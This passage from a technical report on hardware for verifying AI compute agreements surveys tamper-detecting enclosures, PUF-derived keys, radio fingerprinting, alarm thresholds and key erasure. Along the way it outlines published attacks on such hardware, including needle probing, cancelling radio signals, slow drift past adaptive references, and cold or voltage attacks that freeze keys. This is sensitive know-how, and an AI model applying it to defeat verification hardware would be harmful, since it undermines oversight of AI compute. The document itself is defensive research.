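An enclosure around the chip is the hardest to get into, since an attacker would probably need equipment such as a focused ion beam. It also has to fit between the chip and its cooler, so it suits new products better than a retrofit. An enclosure around one board suits accelerators on PCIe cards, and it can also contain a controller like ccAI's. An enclosure around a server with eight H100s keeps the NVLink connections inside. Sealing one tray of an NVL72 leaves its fastest external link exposed, because NVLink cables run from every tray to the rest of the rack. If the whole rack is sealed, only the slower network connections need to be encrypted.

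Larger enclosures are generally quicker to design because they need less integration with a particular accelerator. An enclosure that follows standard dimensions, such as the open MGX rack design that the NVL72 uses, could fit equipment from several manufacturers. But a break-in to a larger enclosure exposes more accelerators. If breaching a sealed rack costs $100,000, the attacker pays less than $1,400 for each of its 72 accelerators. A larger enclosure also has more surface area where flaws can occur.

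A room-sized enclosure consists mostly of doors, cameras, seals and inspectors. Petrie and colleagues recommend researching this approach for accelerators already in service. Most data centres already have cameras. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors first confirm what equipment is present, then monitor the entrances and return for repairs and random checks. This can provide evidence of tampering, but an automatic response is less practical because technicians have legitimate reasons to touch the machines. Small transmitters are also easier to hide in a room than in a sealed server.

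Harack and colleagues also describe a more speculative arrangement for military computers. Inspectors would check a small data centre inside a shipping container, seal it, and let its owner move it to a secret location. But the sensors could reveal that location. A verifier might cause a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's position from when its sensors registered the event.

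### Heat, pipes and cables

A sealed box has to get rid of a lot of heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and a rack of 72 such chips would produce 86 kilowatts, not counting its other components. The designer can run the wall between the chip and its cooler, but then the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. Otherwise the wall surrounds the cooler too, and air or liquid has to carry the heat out.

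Air cooling requires large openings in the enclosure. Cooling one 1,200-watt chip takes about 50 litres of air a second if the air warms by 20°C. At 5 metres a second, that requires an inlet and an outlet of about 100 square centimetres each, easily large enough to admit a probe. For a rack of 72 chips, each opening would be about 0.7 square metres. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would also restrict the airflow, so the fans would have to work harder.

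Liquid cooling needs much smaller openings. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same 1,200 watts at less than 2 litres a minute, and a pipe carrying it at 1 metre a second needs an internal area of only about 0.3 square centimetres. One pair of pipes about 5 centimetres wide could serve the rack. A protective layer that lets liquid through could guard the openings. Alternatively, the designer could seal one loop of liquid permanently inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. No coolant would then cross the boundary, but nobody could repair the inner loop's pump without opening the seal.

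Liquid-cooled trays are also less tall than air-cooled ones, so more accelerators fit in a rack and the cables between them can be shorter. An enclosure that adds height to each tray reduces that advantage. The operator may also have to install new plumbing if the existing servers are air-cooled.

Cables need openings as well. Harack and colleagues advise designers to treat every connection through the wall as both a possible route for attack and a source of evidence. For a network cable, this means encrypting the data before it leaves and recording fingerprints of it for the verifier. A power cable can leak information through small changes in the current, so the designer must smooth those changes or prevent anyone from measuring them in detail. A management cable deserves particular attention because a technician who can update firmware through it may be able to tamper with the server without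 opening the box.

### Repairs and spare capacity

Accelerators often break down, and each repair gives someone a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. Suppose that each accelerator has a probability *p* of needing such a repair within a year, and that failures are independent. For an enclosure with *k* accelerators, the probability of having to open it at least once is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

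The table uses an illustrative 5% for *p* and counts only the heat from the accelerators.

| Boundary | Accelerators | Heat at 1,200 W each | Chance of needing to open it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One board | 1 | 1.2 kW | 5% |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 4.8 kW | 19% |
| Eight-accelerator server | 8 | 9.6 kW | 34% |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 86 kW | 97.5% |

For a sealed rack to be as reliable as a single board, the yearly failure rate per accelerator would have to fall to about 0.07%. Fans, power supplies and network cards inside the seal also fail, so the true probabilities are higher for the same *p*.

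Published failure rates suggest that 5% is plausible. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring training job on about 32,000 accelerators. Accelerator faults, including memory faults, and problems with PCIe devices caused about half of them. With eight accelerators to a server, that half works out to roughly 5 interruptions a year per 100 accelerators. The rate of permanent failures is probably lower, because many interruptions need only an automatic restart.

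Other records suggest higher rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about 17 a year per 100 accelerators from all causes. IBM's figures are more relevant to repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and that many failures required vendor repairs. If these rates are per server, 22% to 46% of servers fail within a year, a range that includes the 34% in the table.

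Harack and colleagues suggest having an inspector present whenever someone works on the enclosed hardware, but nobody knows how much time this would take. The alternative is to leave broken accelerators in place and rely on spares inside the seal. If 5% fail each year, a rack of 72 that needs 65 working has a 2.7% chance of having to be opened in its first year. An eight-accelerator server that needs seven working has a 5.7% chance, even though a larger share of its capacity is spare. Spares therefore work better in large enclosures, because any spare can replace any failed accelerator.

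The rack needs more spares to stay closed for longer. Over three years, it would have to tolerate 15 failures, about a fifth of its accelerators, to keep the chance of opening below 5%. The operator can use the spares until other accelerators fail, so the average loss over the three years is smaller, about 7% of the rack's capacity. These figures assume that accelerators fail independently, but a coolant leak could damage many at once, and no reasonable number of spares would cover that. Simulators such as *AIReSim* (2026), which estimates how many spares a training cluster needs for a given failure rate and recovery time, could give better figures if designers included the wait for an inspector.

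Spares also have to be able to take over a failed accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of TPU accelerators, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. A verifier would also want proof that an accelerator reported as dead is really off, which a power sensor inside the seal could provide.

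### How much extra cost is acceptable

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% with high-level support. The lowest figure applies if a company installs the module largely for its own benefit, perhaps to reassure customers. The middle figure applies if competitors face the same legal duty. The highest applies if senior leaders consider the agreement important enough to justify a visible sacrifice, as governments might under a treaty.

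For a hypothetical $300,000 server, these limits are $3,000–$6,000, $15,000 and $60,000. One module would fit the lowest budget even at $5,000, the ceiling given for the 2024 flexHEG proof of concept. Giving each of the server's eight accelerators its own module would cost up to $40,000, or 13% of the server's price, and would require political support.

Lost performance counts against the same budget. In the worst case, ccAI reduced the number of words an accelerator produced per second by 5.4%, so an operator would need 5.7% more accelerators to do the same work. That alone exceeds the regulatory allowance, even without the price of the controller or the enclosure. Adding the 7% average loss from a rack that stays sealed for three years brings the total to about 13%. A single observing card in its own small enclosure could therefore suit a voluntary scheme, while controllers in the data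 path of sealed racks would probably require a treaty or similar commitment.

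## Detecting physical modification, down to less than a micron

Laboratories can rewire a chip at a scale of nanometres, so some developers of tamper-detecting hardware promise protection against changes smaller than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). They may mean that a sensor detects a change that small, or that an enclosure detects the far larger tool or opening an attacker needs to reach the chip.

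An attacker normally has to take a chip out of the server to edit it. A focused ion beam, for example, works inside a vacuum chamber. Removing the chip leaves an opening several centimetres wide. An enclosure that reliably detects such an opening can prevent a nanometre-scale edit, even if its sensors can't measure anything smaller than a millimetre. For a retrofit, detecting access is more realistic than detecting the edit itself, because sensors outside the chip can't observe its wiring directly.

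### Tamper meshes

A tamper mesh is a dense pattern of conducting tracks in the wall of an enclosure. The simplest way to monitor it is to check continuity. A circuit sends a current through each track and raises an alarm if the current stops.

A hole stops the current only if it cuts all the way across a track. Suppose that the tracks and the gaps between them all have width *w*. The attacker's best choice is to centre the hole on a gap, where it has to cover half the gap and a full track before it cuts anything completely. Continuity therefore guarantees detection only from a diameter of:

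*D* = 2 × (*w*/2 + *w*) = 3*w*

A second layer of tracks that covers the gaps reduces this to 2*w*. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) compares commercial products this way. The envelope of the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, should detect any hole of about 300 microns or more, roughly four times the width of a human hair. HP's Atalla module has tracks and gaps of 1 millimetre, which gives 3 millimetres by the formula above.

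A circuit can also measure each track's resistance, which rises if a hole removes part of the track's width, but the change is tiny. In the cover that Immler and colleagues built, each conductor is roughly 6 metres long, folded back and forth. Halving its width over a tenth of a millimetre would raise its resistance by about 0.002%, as would warming the copper by less than a hundredth of a degree. An attacker might also measure a track and replace it with a matching resistor.

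Capacitance is harder to imitate. Two conductors separated by an insulator can store electric charge, and their capacitance is approximately:

*C* = *εA*/*d*

Here *A* is the area where the two conductors overlap, *d* is the distance between them and *ε* depends on the insulator. The module applies an alternating voltage to one conductor and measures the current that reaches the other, which is proportional to *C*. It raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the value recorded at enrolment.

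The cover by Immler and colleagues is a flexible circuit board 243 microns thick, with tracks and gaps of 100 microns. Sixteen conductors on one layer cross sixteen on another at 256 measuring points. Each point consists of about 1,800 tiny crossings with a combined capacitance of 40 to 50 picofarads, so one crossing contributes about 25 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a thousandth of a picofarad). The circuit measures differences between neighbouring points with a noise of 1.7 femtofarads, so it should detect the loss of a single crossing a tenth of a millimetre wide.

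The formula also shows why a claim of sub-micron sensitivity needs explaining: the sensor can respond to a sub-nanometre change spread over a large area but miss a micron-wide hole. The insulator between the two layers is 12 microns thick. If it became half a nanometre thinner across one whole measuring point, the reading would change by about as much as the noise. A hole 1 micron wide through one crossing would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the crossing's area and change the reading by 0.002 femtofarads, which is less than 1/800 of the noise.

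Immler and colleagues designed the cover to detect holes of 300 microns and argue that smaller ones are of little practical use. The tip of a probing needle may be only 1 micron wide, but the shaft behind it is often about 500 microns. A fine drill can reach about 15 times its diameter, so a 300-micron drill reaches 4.5 millimetres at best, but the circuit board lies 7.4 millimetres below the cover's surface. They consider laser drilling impractical because it tends to make cone-shaped holes, and they do not assess chemical solvents. Some manufacturers can make tracks 25 microns wide, which would reduce the smallest hole the cover is guaranteed to detect to 75 microns, but finer tracks have more manufacturing defects and cost more.

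### Deriving a key from the enclosure

Conventional meshes need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise cut the power, drill through the mesh and repair it before turning the module back on. An enclosure can work without a battery if it acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret that is hard to copy. No two meshes have exactly the same capacitances, even if they share a design and a factory.

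At enrolment, the module measures the mesh, turns the results into a key and encrypts its secrets with that key. It then discards the key, so there is no usable key to steal while the module is off. Each time the module starts, it measures the mesh again to recreate the key. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements produce a different key and the secrets stay encrypted.

Immler and others first built such a mesh as an envelope called B-TREPID, presented in 2018. When they pierced it with a 0.3-millimetre drill, the capacitances shifted and the data inside became unreadable. B-TREPID required a custom manufacturing process, but they made the 2019 cover with ordinary flexible circuit boards, which several suppliers could produce. They measured 115 copies of the cover and found that, under ideal conditions, each could supply about 665 bits of secret information, well above the 256 bits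 of a strong encryption key.

The measurements are never exactly the same twice. At room temperature, each of the cover's 128 difference values has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong in a given reading, so the chance of at least one error is up to 12%. A single error would produce a useless key. The module corrects errors using extra data stored at enrolment, but this can also correct the errors caused by minor damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes this as a dilemma, because the enclosure has to tolerate changes in its environment while remaining sensitive to attacks. The number of errors the module can correct works like an alarm threshold.

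Immler and colleagues keep measuring the mesh while the module is running, because the key is then in its memory and recreating the key at startup no longer protects it. One scan takes about 38 milliseconds, or 384 if the circuit repeats each measurement ten times to reduce noise. The measuring unit also sends the rest of the module a "heartbeat" signal whose frequency varies at random. Cutting the alarm wire interrupts the heartbeat, which counts as an alarm.

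*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) also combines a PUF cover with faster detection during operation. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key could take seconds, whereas active sensing can respond in closer to a millisecond. They also note that an attacker might read the secret from the chip's internal wiring after the module recreates it. Designers can place that wiring where nobody can reach it without first destroying the mesh.

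### Radio fingerprints of a whole server

Covering a complete server with a fine mesh is difficult, partly because air, coolant and cables need openings. Radio waves can monitor a larger space with only a few antennas. One antenna transmits inside a metal case, and another receives the waves after they reflect off the walls and components. The strength of the received signal at different frequencies forms a fingerprint of the interior, which changes when a foreign object is present.

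Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte, in *Enclosure-PUF*, demonstrated the idea on off-the-shelf computers and described it as easy to retrofit. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, then tested it with a robot that lowered metal needles through holes drilled beforehand. At each frequency, they compared the current signal strength *a* with the reference *b*. Their measure simplifies to:

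*d* = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²)

*d* is 0 for identical signals and about 0.005 for a signal 10% stronger than the reference. The alarm depends on the average of *d* across 500 frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz.

In an empty aluminium box, the system reliably detected the thinnest needle in the study, 0.1 millimetres wide, once it was 16 millimetres deep. The team tried this needle at 21 positions. Shallow insertions were harder to detect. With a 0.3-millimetre needle, the signal began to change noticeably only at a depth of about 10 millimetres.

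The team then used a working Dell server for ten days, alternating its processors between idle and full load, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C. Before the test, the team recorded 300 readings under normal use and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. A laboratory instrument detected the needle, which was 1 millimetre wide and inserted 40 millimetres deep, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, depending on when they measured. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108 positions. Neither produced a false alarm, but the team set the thresholds so that none of the normal readings would trigger one.

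These rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The team left out 53 of the 170 lid holes that a needle could enter, nearly all of them in a poorly covered area. If needles in all 53 had escaped detection, even the laboratory instrument would have detected only about 68% of needles across the 170 holes. Radio detection is also weak within a quarter of a wavelength of the walls, which is up to about 3.5 centimetres at the lower frequencies. In the test server, this zone probably included the underside of the motherboard. Extra antennas could cover some blind spots, but protecting the underside would require a redesign.

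Staat and colleagues did not try drilling into a running server, although they expect this to disturb the signal. They also did not test a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would reflect much less of the signal than solid metal. Their tests did not cover the temperature changes and shocks of shipping, long-term ageing, or attackers who study the system in advance.

A well-prepared attacker might build a replica of the server, measure how a needle changes the signal and transmit a second signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, propose a defence. They put a panel with 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer. Each reflector can switch between two states, and changing the pattern of states alters the paths of the radio waves. An attacker who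 doesn't know the current pattern can't calculate the right cancelling signal.

The team calculated the attack's effect from recorded measurements rather than transmitting a real cancelling signal. When the simulated attacker used an average over many patterns, the system missed fewer than 10% of needles with a frequency band at least 320 megahertz wide. The original system used a much wider band of 7 gigahertz, which might conflict with radio regulations.

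Narrow bands, however, make detection less reliable. With the full 7 gigahertz, the system detected a 0.3-millimetre needle, inserted 20 millimetres, at all 250 positions. With 20 megahertz and one fixed pattern, it missed it at 77% of them. Choosing a better pattern considerably reduced the misses, and the team could do this without knowing where an attacker would insert the needle. They looked for patterns that made the received signal as weak as possible, because many reflections then cancel each other out and even a small disturbance disrupts the cancellation.

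### Electrical and environmental sensors

The chips on a circuit board draw power from a shared network of copper layers and capacitors. A module connected to this network can inject a small alternating current and measure the resulting voltage. The ratio of voltage to current, called the impedance, varies with frequency in a pattern that depends on the attached components. Removing, replacing or adding a component can change this pattern, so the module compares it with a reference and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

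The method responds to an electrical connection, so it has no minimum hole size. It can miss someone who opens the case without touching a circuit, and it is poorly suited to detecting fine probes. A probe that adds 1 picofarad would change the capacitance of a 10-picofarad data line by 10%, but would change that of a 1-microfarad power network by only one part in a million. Staat and colleagues mention a proposal to measure the impedance of the lines between a processor and other chips instead, which would be better suited to detecting a probe on those lines. A retrofitted module would need an electrical connection to each line it monitored.

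Other sensors look for the conditions that an attack creates. As Halak, in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, points out, each type detects a specific kind of attack:

- A light sensor in a dark enclosure can detect an opening, unless the attacker works in darkness.
- Temperature sensors can detect an attempt to freeze the module's memory, since very cold memory keeps its contents for longer after losing power. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring the rate of temperature change as well.
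- Voltage sensors watch for the brief disturbances that make a chip skip a security check. Electronic Specifier's *The importance of anti-tamper solutions in an era of evolving security threats* mentions successful attacks of this kind on the Raspberry Pi and Xbox.
- Radiation sensors can detect X-rays, which an attacker might use to examine the mesh or to make it harder for memory to erase its contents.

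These sensors can also restrict how people use and transport the module. IBM specifies an ambient temperature of only 10 to 35°C for its 4765. Immler and colleagues note that manufacturers usually ship such battery-powered devices by priority delivery, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because the sensors are already active and heat or rough handling could trigger them. A module inside an AI server would have to tolerate heat from the neighbouring accelerators and still detect an attack.

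### The exposed back of a chip

Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips with their circuits facing the circuit board and the bare back of the silicon facing the cooler. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so someone who removes the cooler can observe or disturb the circuits from behind. A protective mesh in the chip's upper wiring layers does not cover the back. Staat and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers bypassed a chip's tamper detection by probing the chip from the back.

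AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) described such an attack on one of its existing FPGAs (configurable chips). The researcher Antonio Saavedra used light to read configuration data as it passed through the chip unencrypted. The attack required specialised laboratory equipment and unrestricted access to the back of the silicon, but no physical contact with the circuits. AMD considers this outside the protection these chips offer. For customers at higher risk, it suggests coatings and tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures. Such an enclosure can detect someone bringing the equipment close enough for the attack, though not the light itself.

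Two months later, AMD announced a range of chips called Versal TR. According to the company's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a protective chip containing sensors over the entire back of the main one. The device won't start if someone tampers with the protective chip or removes it. It also has a new detector for voltage disturbances that affect two power supplies at once.

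AMD's press release gives no test results to support these claims. It does not state how small a change the sensors can detect, which attacks AMD tried, or how often false alarms occur. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports the same features and adds no independent tests.

AMD bonds the protective chip during manufacture, so nobody can add it to an accelerator already in service. A new attestation module could hold its keys in a Versal TR chip, but this would protect only the module, not the accelerator it monitors. AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. Designers can start now with standard versions that fit the same circuit board.

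TamperSec, the hardware security company whose founder estimated the cost of ion-beam edits, is developing enclosures that operators can retrofit to servers already in service. It says the enclosures prevent nanometre modifications to AI chips. Its designs include layers of sensors and conducting tracks, which suggests that they detect someone getting into the enclosure rather than the edit itself. This could work, since an attacker has to reach the chip before editing it. But TamperSec appears to have published no test results showing the smallest hole or probe its enclosures detect, or how often they raise false alarms.

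### The published tests compared

The table lists the methods by the smallest hole or probe for which their developers have published a test or design figure.

| Method and hardware | Smallest hole or probe | Detection | False alarms | Not tested or assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Tamper Radio, empty metal box | 0.1 mm metal needle, 16 mm deep | Reliable at 21 positions | No long-term rate | Heat, fans, drilling, non-metal probes |
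| Anti-Tamper Radio with reflecting panel, desktop computer | 0.3 mm metal needle, 20 mm deep | All 250 positions with a 7 GHz band; about 76% with 20 MHz and the fan off | None, by choice of threshold | Drilling, non-metal probes, real cancelling signals |
| Enclosure PUFs: B-TREPID and the 2019 cover | 0.3 mm hole | B-TREPID's data became unreadable; the cover's design guarantees a cut track | Up to 0.1% of values wrong at room temperature, before correction | Solvents |
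| Anti-Tamper Radio, running server | 1 mm metal needle, 40 mm deep | 97–99% with a laboratory instrument, 77–92% with cheap chips, in the well-covered area | None in 10 days, by choice of threshold | Drilling, non-metal probes, shipping, ageing |
| AMD Versal TR | No size published | No rate published | No rate published | No tests published |
| TamperSec enclosure | No size published | No rate published | No rate published | No tests published |

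The thinnest probe in the table is 0.1 millimetres wide, or 100 microns. In every test with a stated size, the researchers detected a tool or a hole. None of them showed a sensor detecting a sub-micron change to a chip. Staat and colleagues think that much higher-frequency radio waves might eventually detect objects smaller than 100 microns, which would still be far from directly measuring a chip edit.

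A resolution of 0.1 to 1 millimetre may be enough to detect most physical attacks, because the attacker has to insert a needle, a drill or something larger. A verifier should be more concerned about gaps in coverage. A system that detects a hair-thin needle in the middle of a server offers little protection if an attacker can reach the same wiring from underneath.

### Setting the alarm threshold

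Every method in this section requires a decision about how far a reading can depart from the reference before the module raises an alarm. Heat, vibration, fans and ageing change the readings even without tampering. Raising the threshold prevents the false alarms they cause, but it also lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

Suppose that normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A small intrusion moves the centre to 4 and a large one moves it to 8, without changing the spread. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If the module takes one reading a second, the results are:

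| Alarm threshold | False alarms per module per year | Small intrusion missed in one reading | Large intrusion missed in one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 720,000 | 2.3% | Almost never |
| 4 | About 1,000 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 6 | About 0.03 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Only the highest threshold is practical, because a false alarm may erase the module's keys. Even at that threshold, a fleet of 10,000 modules would have about 300 false alarms a year. The module detects large intrusions well but misses nearly all small ones in any single reading.

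Suppose that a heavy workload warms the server and shifts the normal readings from 0 to 2. With the threshold at 6, false alarms rise to a rate of about 1,000 a year while the server is warm. Raising the threshold to 8 restores the original rate. But once the server cools, a single reading misses half of the large intrusions, and an attacker can wait until then.

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured this effect with an ordinary computer fan. Using a 20-megahertz band and random reflector patterns, their system missed about 24% of needles with the fan off and raised no false alarms. With the fan on and the same threshold, 83% of normal readings triggered an alarm. When they raised the threshold enough to stop the false alarms, the system missed 77% of needles.

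The team searched for a pattern on the reflecting panel that kept the signal as steady as possible while the fan ran. With that pattern and a new threshold, the system missed 23% of needles and raised no false alarms. The pattern moved the two curves apart, whereas a new threshold alone would only have changed the point chosen between them.

Averaging several readings can also separate the curves. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of readings, and Immler and colleagues found almost exactly this: ten repeats reduced their cover's noise from 1.7 to 0.5 femtofarads, and twenty reduced it to 0.4. But twenty repeats take three-quarters of a second, which gives an attacker more time. Averaging also doesn't help with slow changes, such as those caused by heat, or with a needle in a place the sensor covers poorly. In the test by Staat and colleagues, some positions stayed harder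 to detect than others throughout the ten days.

Staat and colleagues suggest gradually updating the module's reference so that slow changes from ageing don't build up into a false alarm. An attacker might exploit this by making changes slowly enough for the module to accept each one, a risk they say needs more research.

The published tests are also too short to show that a threshold would work across a data centre. Even if Staat and colleagues had fixed their threshold in advance, ten days without a false alarm would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.3 false alarms a day. That is about 110 a year for one server, or 3,000 a day for 10,000 servers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one per server per year, a team would need about three server-years without a false alarm. Running 100 servers for 11 days would provide that, but would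 not show the effects of ageing or seasonal temperatures.

Combining sensors helps, but the designer still has to choose between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose a mesh and a radio system each miss 20% of intrusions, and their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm, they miss only 4% together, but their false alarms add up. If the alarm requires both, false alarms become rare, but the pair misses 36%. Petrie and Aarne prefer a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point. Each sensor then needs a very low false-alarm rate.

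## Erasing keys when tampering is detected

Once a sensor detects tampering, the module has to erase its keys before the intruder can read them. A working circuit can erase a key in well under a thousandth of a second. The harder problems are that an attacker may stop the circuit from working, and that the server may keep computing without the module.

### From the alarm to an empty memory

The module's most valuable secret is its private signing key. If the module also encrypts traffic, it holds temporary keys for its current connections. It may also store logs that the prover wants to keep confidential. Designers can encrypt all the stored secrets with one master key, so the module only has to erase that key (32 bytes for a 256-bit key) to make the rest unreadable. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes enclosures that work this way.

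The master key must be kept in memory that a circuit can clear at once. Immler and colleagues rule out permanent memory because an attacker can extract its contents while the device is off. The tamper response also has to clear the decrypted signing key and connection keys, which sit in working memory and processor registers while the module runs. If it cleared only the master key, an intruder could still find a usable signing key.

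The cover that Immler and colleagues built triggers erasure when a track breaks, or when a capacitance drifts too far from its startup value, changes too quickly between scans, or differs from the average by more than 15%. Some modules also erase their keys when the temperature leaves a set range, which for one HP Atalla model is −20 to 100°C. The erasing circuit should overwrite the memory rather than just cut its power. It should also work without the main processor, which may have crashed or be running the attacker's code.

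Nobody outside the module can see whether its memory has been erased. The module can read the memory back, but a reading from a circuit under attack proves little. The verifier can tell only that the module has stopped signing, which would also happen if an attacker had frozen it with its key intact. It is therefore safest to revoke the module's public key after any unexplained silence, so that the verifier rejects later signatures even if someone recovers the private key. Revocation doesn't protect confidential data, because anyone who recovers the master key can still decrypt the module's storage.

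### How long an intruder needs

The response succeeds if:

detection delay + erasure time < time the intruder needs to reach the key

The time an intruder takes is counted from the first change that the sensors can detect, and a strong box alone adds little to it. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak of the US National Security Agency, who said that the best safes hold out against an expert for only several minutes. They consider self-erasure essential because some attackers will spend weeks or months on one device.

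The module has more than enough time to detect a drill. A drill advancing 1 millimetre a second would take more than 7 seconds to reach the circuit board beneath the cover designed by Immler and colleagues, long enough for the module to complete 19 of its slower, 384-millisecond scans. The team calculates that a circuit measuring more points in parallel could finish a basic scan in under 5 milliseconds.

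An attack through the power supply can leave almost no time to erase the key. *Chypothermia* (Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Chypnosis, in which a sudden drop in supply voltage froze a chip with its data intact. The chip's sensor detected the problem, but the key-clearing logic had to wait for the next clock tick, and the clock had already stopped. Researchers have since proposed circuits that clear the key without waiting for the clock.

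### Battery or enclosure-derived key

A battery-backed module keeps its master key in battery-powered memory, and the same battery runs the sensors while the server is off. A module with a PUF enclosure doesn't store its master key but derives it again at each start.

| | Battery-backed key | PUF-derived key |
|---|---|---|
| Where the master key is while the power is off | In battery-backed memory | Nowhere |
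| Response to an intrusion while the power is off | Erasure within about a millisecond | None at the time; the damage changes the key at the next start |
| Response to an intrusion while the module runs | Erasure within about a millisecond | Too slow without separate sensors, since deriving the key may take seconds |
| Main weakness | A flat battery loses the keys | The key is in memory while in use, and damage may change only part of it |

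Running on a battery also limits how well the sensors work. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* argues that low-power operation conflicts with sensitive measurement. The measuring circuit that Immler and colleagues built draws 0.6 watts, or 15.8 kilowatt-hours over three years, roughly the capacity of a home storage battery. A small battery-powered module therefore has to measure less often or less precisely. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect*, the manual for a commercial security module, guarantees a battery life of at least three years. If a module's battery runs flat, the module loses its keys, and nobody can be sure the enclosure stayed intact afterwards.

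A PUF enclosure needs no battery, but a hole may destroy only part of the key. Immler and colleagues estimate that one 0.3-millimetre hole changes at least 23 of the cover's 128 values and removes about 80 bits of secret information, which is too much to guess. When they repaired the damage carefully, only 8 values remained wrong. Each holds about 3.5 bits, so an attacker would have to guess about 28 bits, or a few hundred million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. The attacker would also need all the other values, and the team knew of no way to exploit such a small hole. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* proposes an error-correction scheme that, in simulation, provided 100 bits of security against a drilling attack.

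For a server that is on nearly all the time, it makes sense to combine the methods, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. The PUF protects the keys while the power is off, and active sensing takes over once the module has started. The server's power supply can then run precise sensors, and the module needs only a small energy reserve to clear its working memory if the power fails.

### Data that outlasts the power supply

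Memory can keep its data for a while after it loses power, an effect known as data remanence. A computer's main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, and cold slows the leak. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) cites an experiment in which Halderman and colleagues cooled a chip to −50°C and found 99.9% of its data intact minutes after switching it off, which is long enough to read the chip in another computer.

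Designers therefore prefer to keep keys in static memory (SRAM) inside the processor chip, where each bit is the state of a tiny circuit. *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2009) notes that sufficient cold can preserve this state too. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), however, reports that SRAM inside processors retains very little after a brief power loss, even when very cold. It also describes Voltboot, an attack that requires access to a chip's power pins. The attackers kept the SRAM powered through a restart and recovered all its data, so cutting the main supply does not reliably erase a key.

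A key that stays in the same memory cells for years can also leave a trace. The cells age differently depending on the bit they hold, which affects the values they show when the chip next starts. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) reports partly recovering images from chips after artificially ageing them. Combining several chips that had held the same image improved the result, but an attacker could not do this with modules that each have their own key. A module can reduce the trace by regularly inverting the stored bits, so that each cell holds 0 and 1 for equal time.

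Cold and abnormal voltages can thus preserve a key, which is one reason why modules monitor both. They can also disable the tamper response. Khojasteh Dana and colleagues used extreme cold to stop the clocks of commercial chips and disable their clock and voltage sensors, while the chips kept their data. They also tested OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, by running its design on an FPGA with a recent clock sensor added. The sensor did not trigger, so the erasure never began. This matters for AI verification because, according to Ansari, the flexHEG proposals recommend designs such as OpenTitan for the guarantee processor. To carry out the attack, an attacker must possess the device and have laboratory equipment to read the frozen key, though this equipment can often be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour.

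A temperature sensor can detect such cooling, but its limits must allow for normal use. A drone in the Arctic has to work at −40°C, and Khojasteh Dana and colleagues found a variant of the attack that stays above that temperature. A server room never gets anywhere near that cold, so an installed module could treat anything below 0°C as an attack. The module would have to travel to the data centre without its signing key, because a cold aircraft hold could otherwise trigger the response. The team also built a sensor that heats itself to stay within its working range, and it withstood the attack.

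### What the module cannot erase

These measures protect only the secrets inside the module. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are in the accelerators' memory and may also be in the host server's main memory and on its drives. Even if a PCIe card had permission to overwrite an H100's memory, it would need at least 0.6 seconds, and the prover could unplug the card first. Cutting the server's power is quicker, but some data in main memory would survive for a while.

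Whether this matters depends on who owns the weights. Under a treaty, the prover usually owns them and has no reason to steal its own model. But Petrie and colleagues suggest that one state could run another's model on flexHEG devices without being able to copy it. To prevent copying, the enclosure would have to cover the accelerators' memory, and the tamper response would have to clear that memory.

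A treaty has a more basic problem, which is that a forbidden training run can continue after the module has erased its keys.

### Making the server depend on the module

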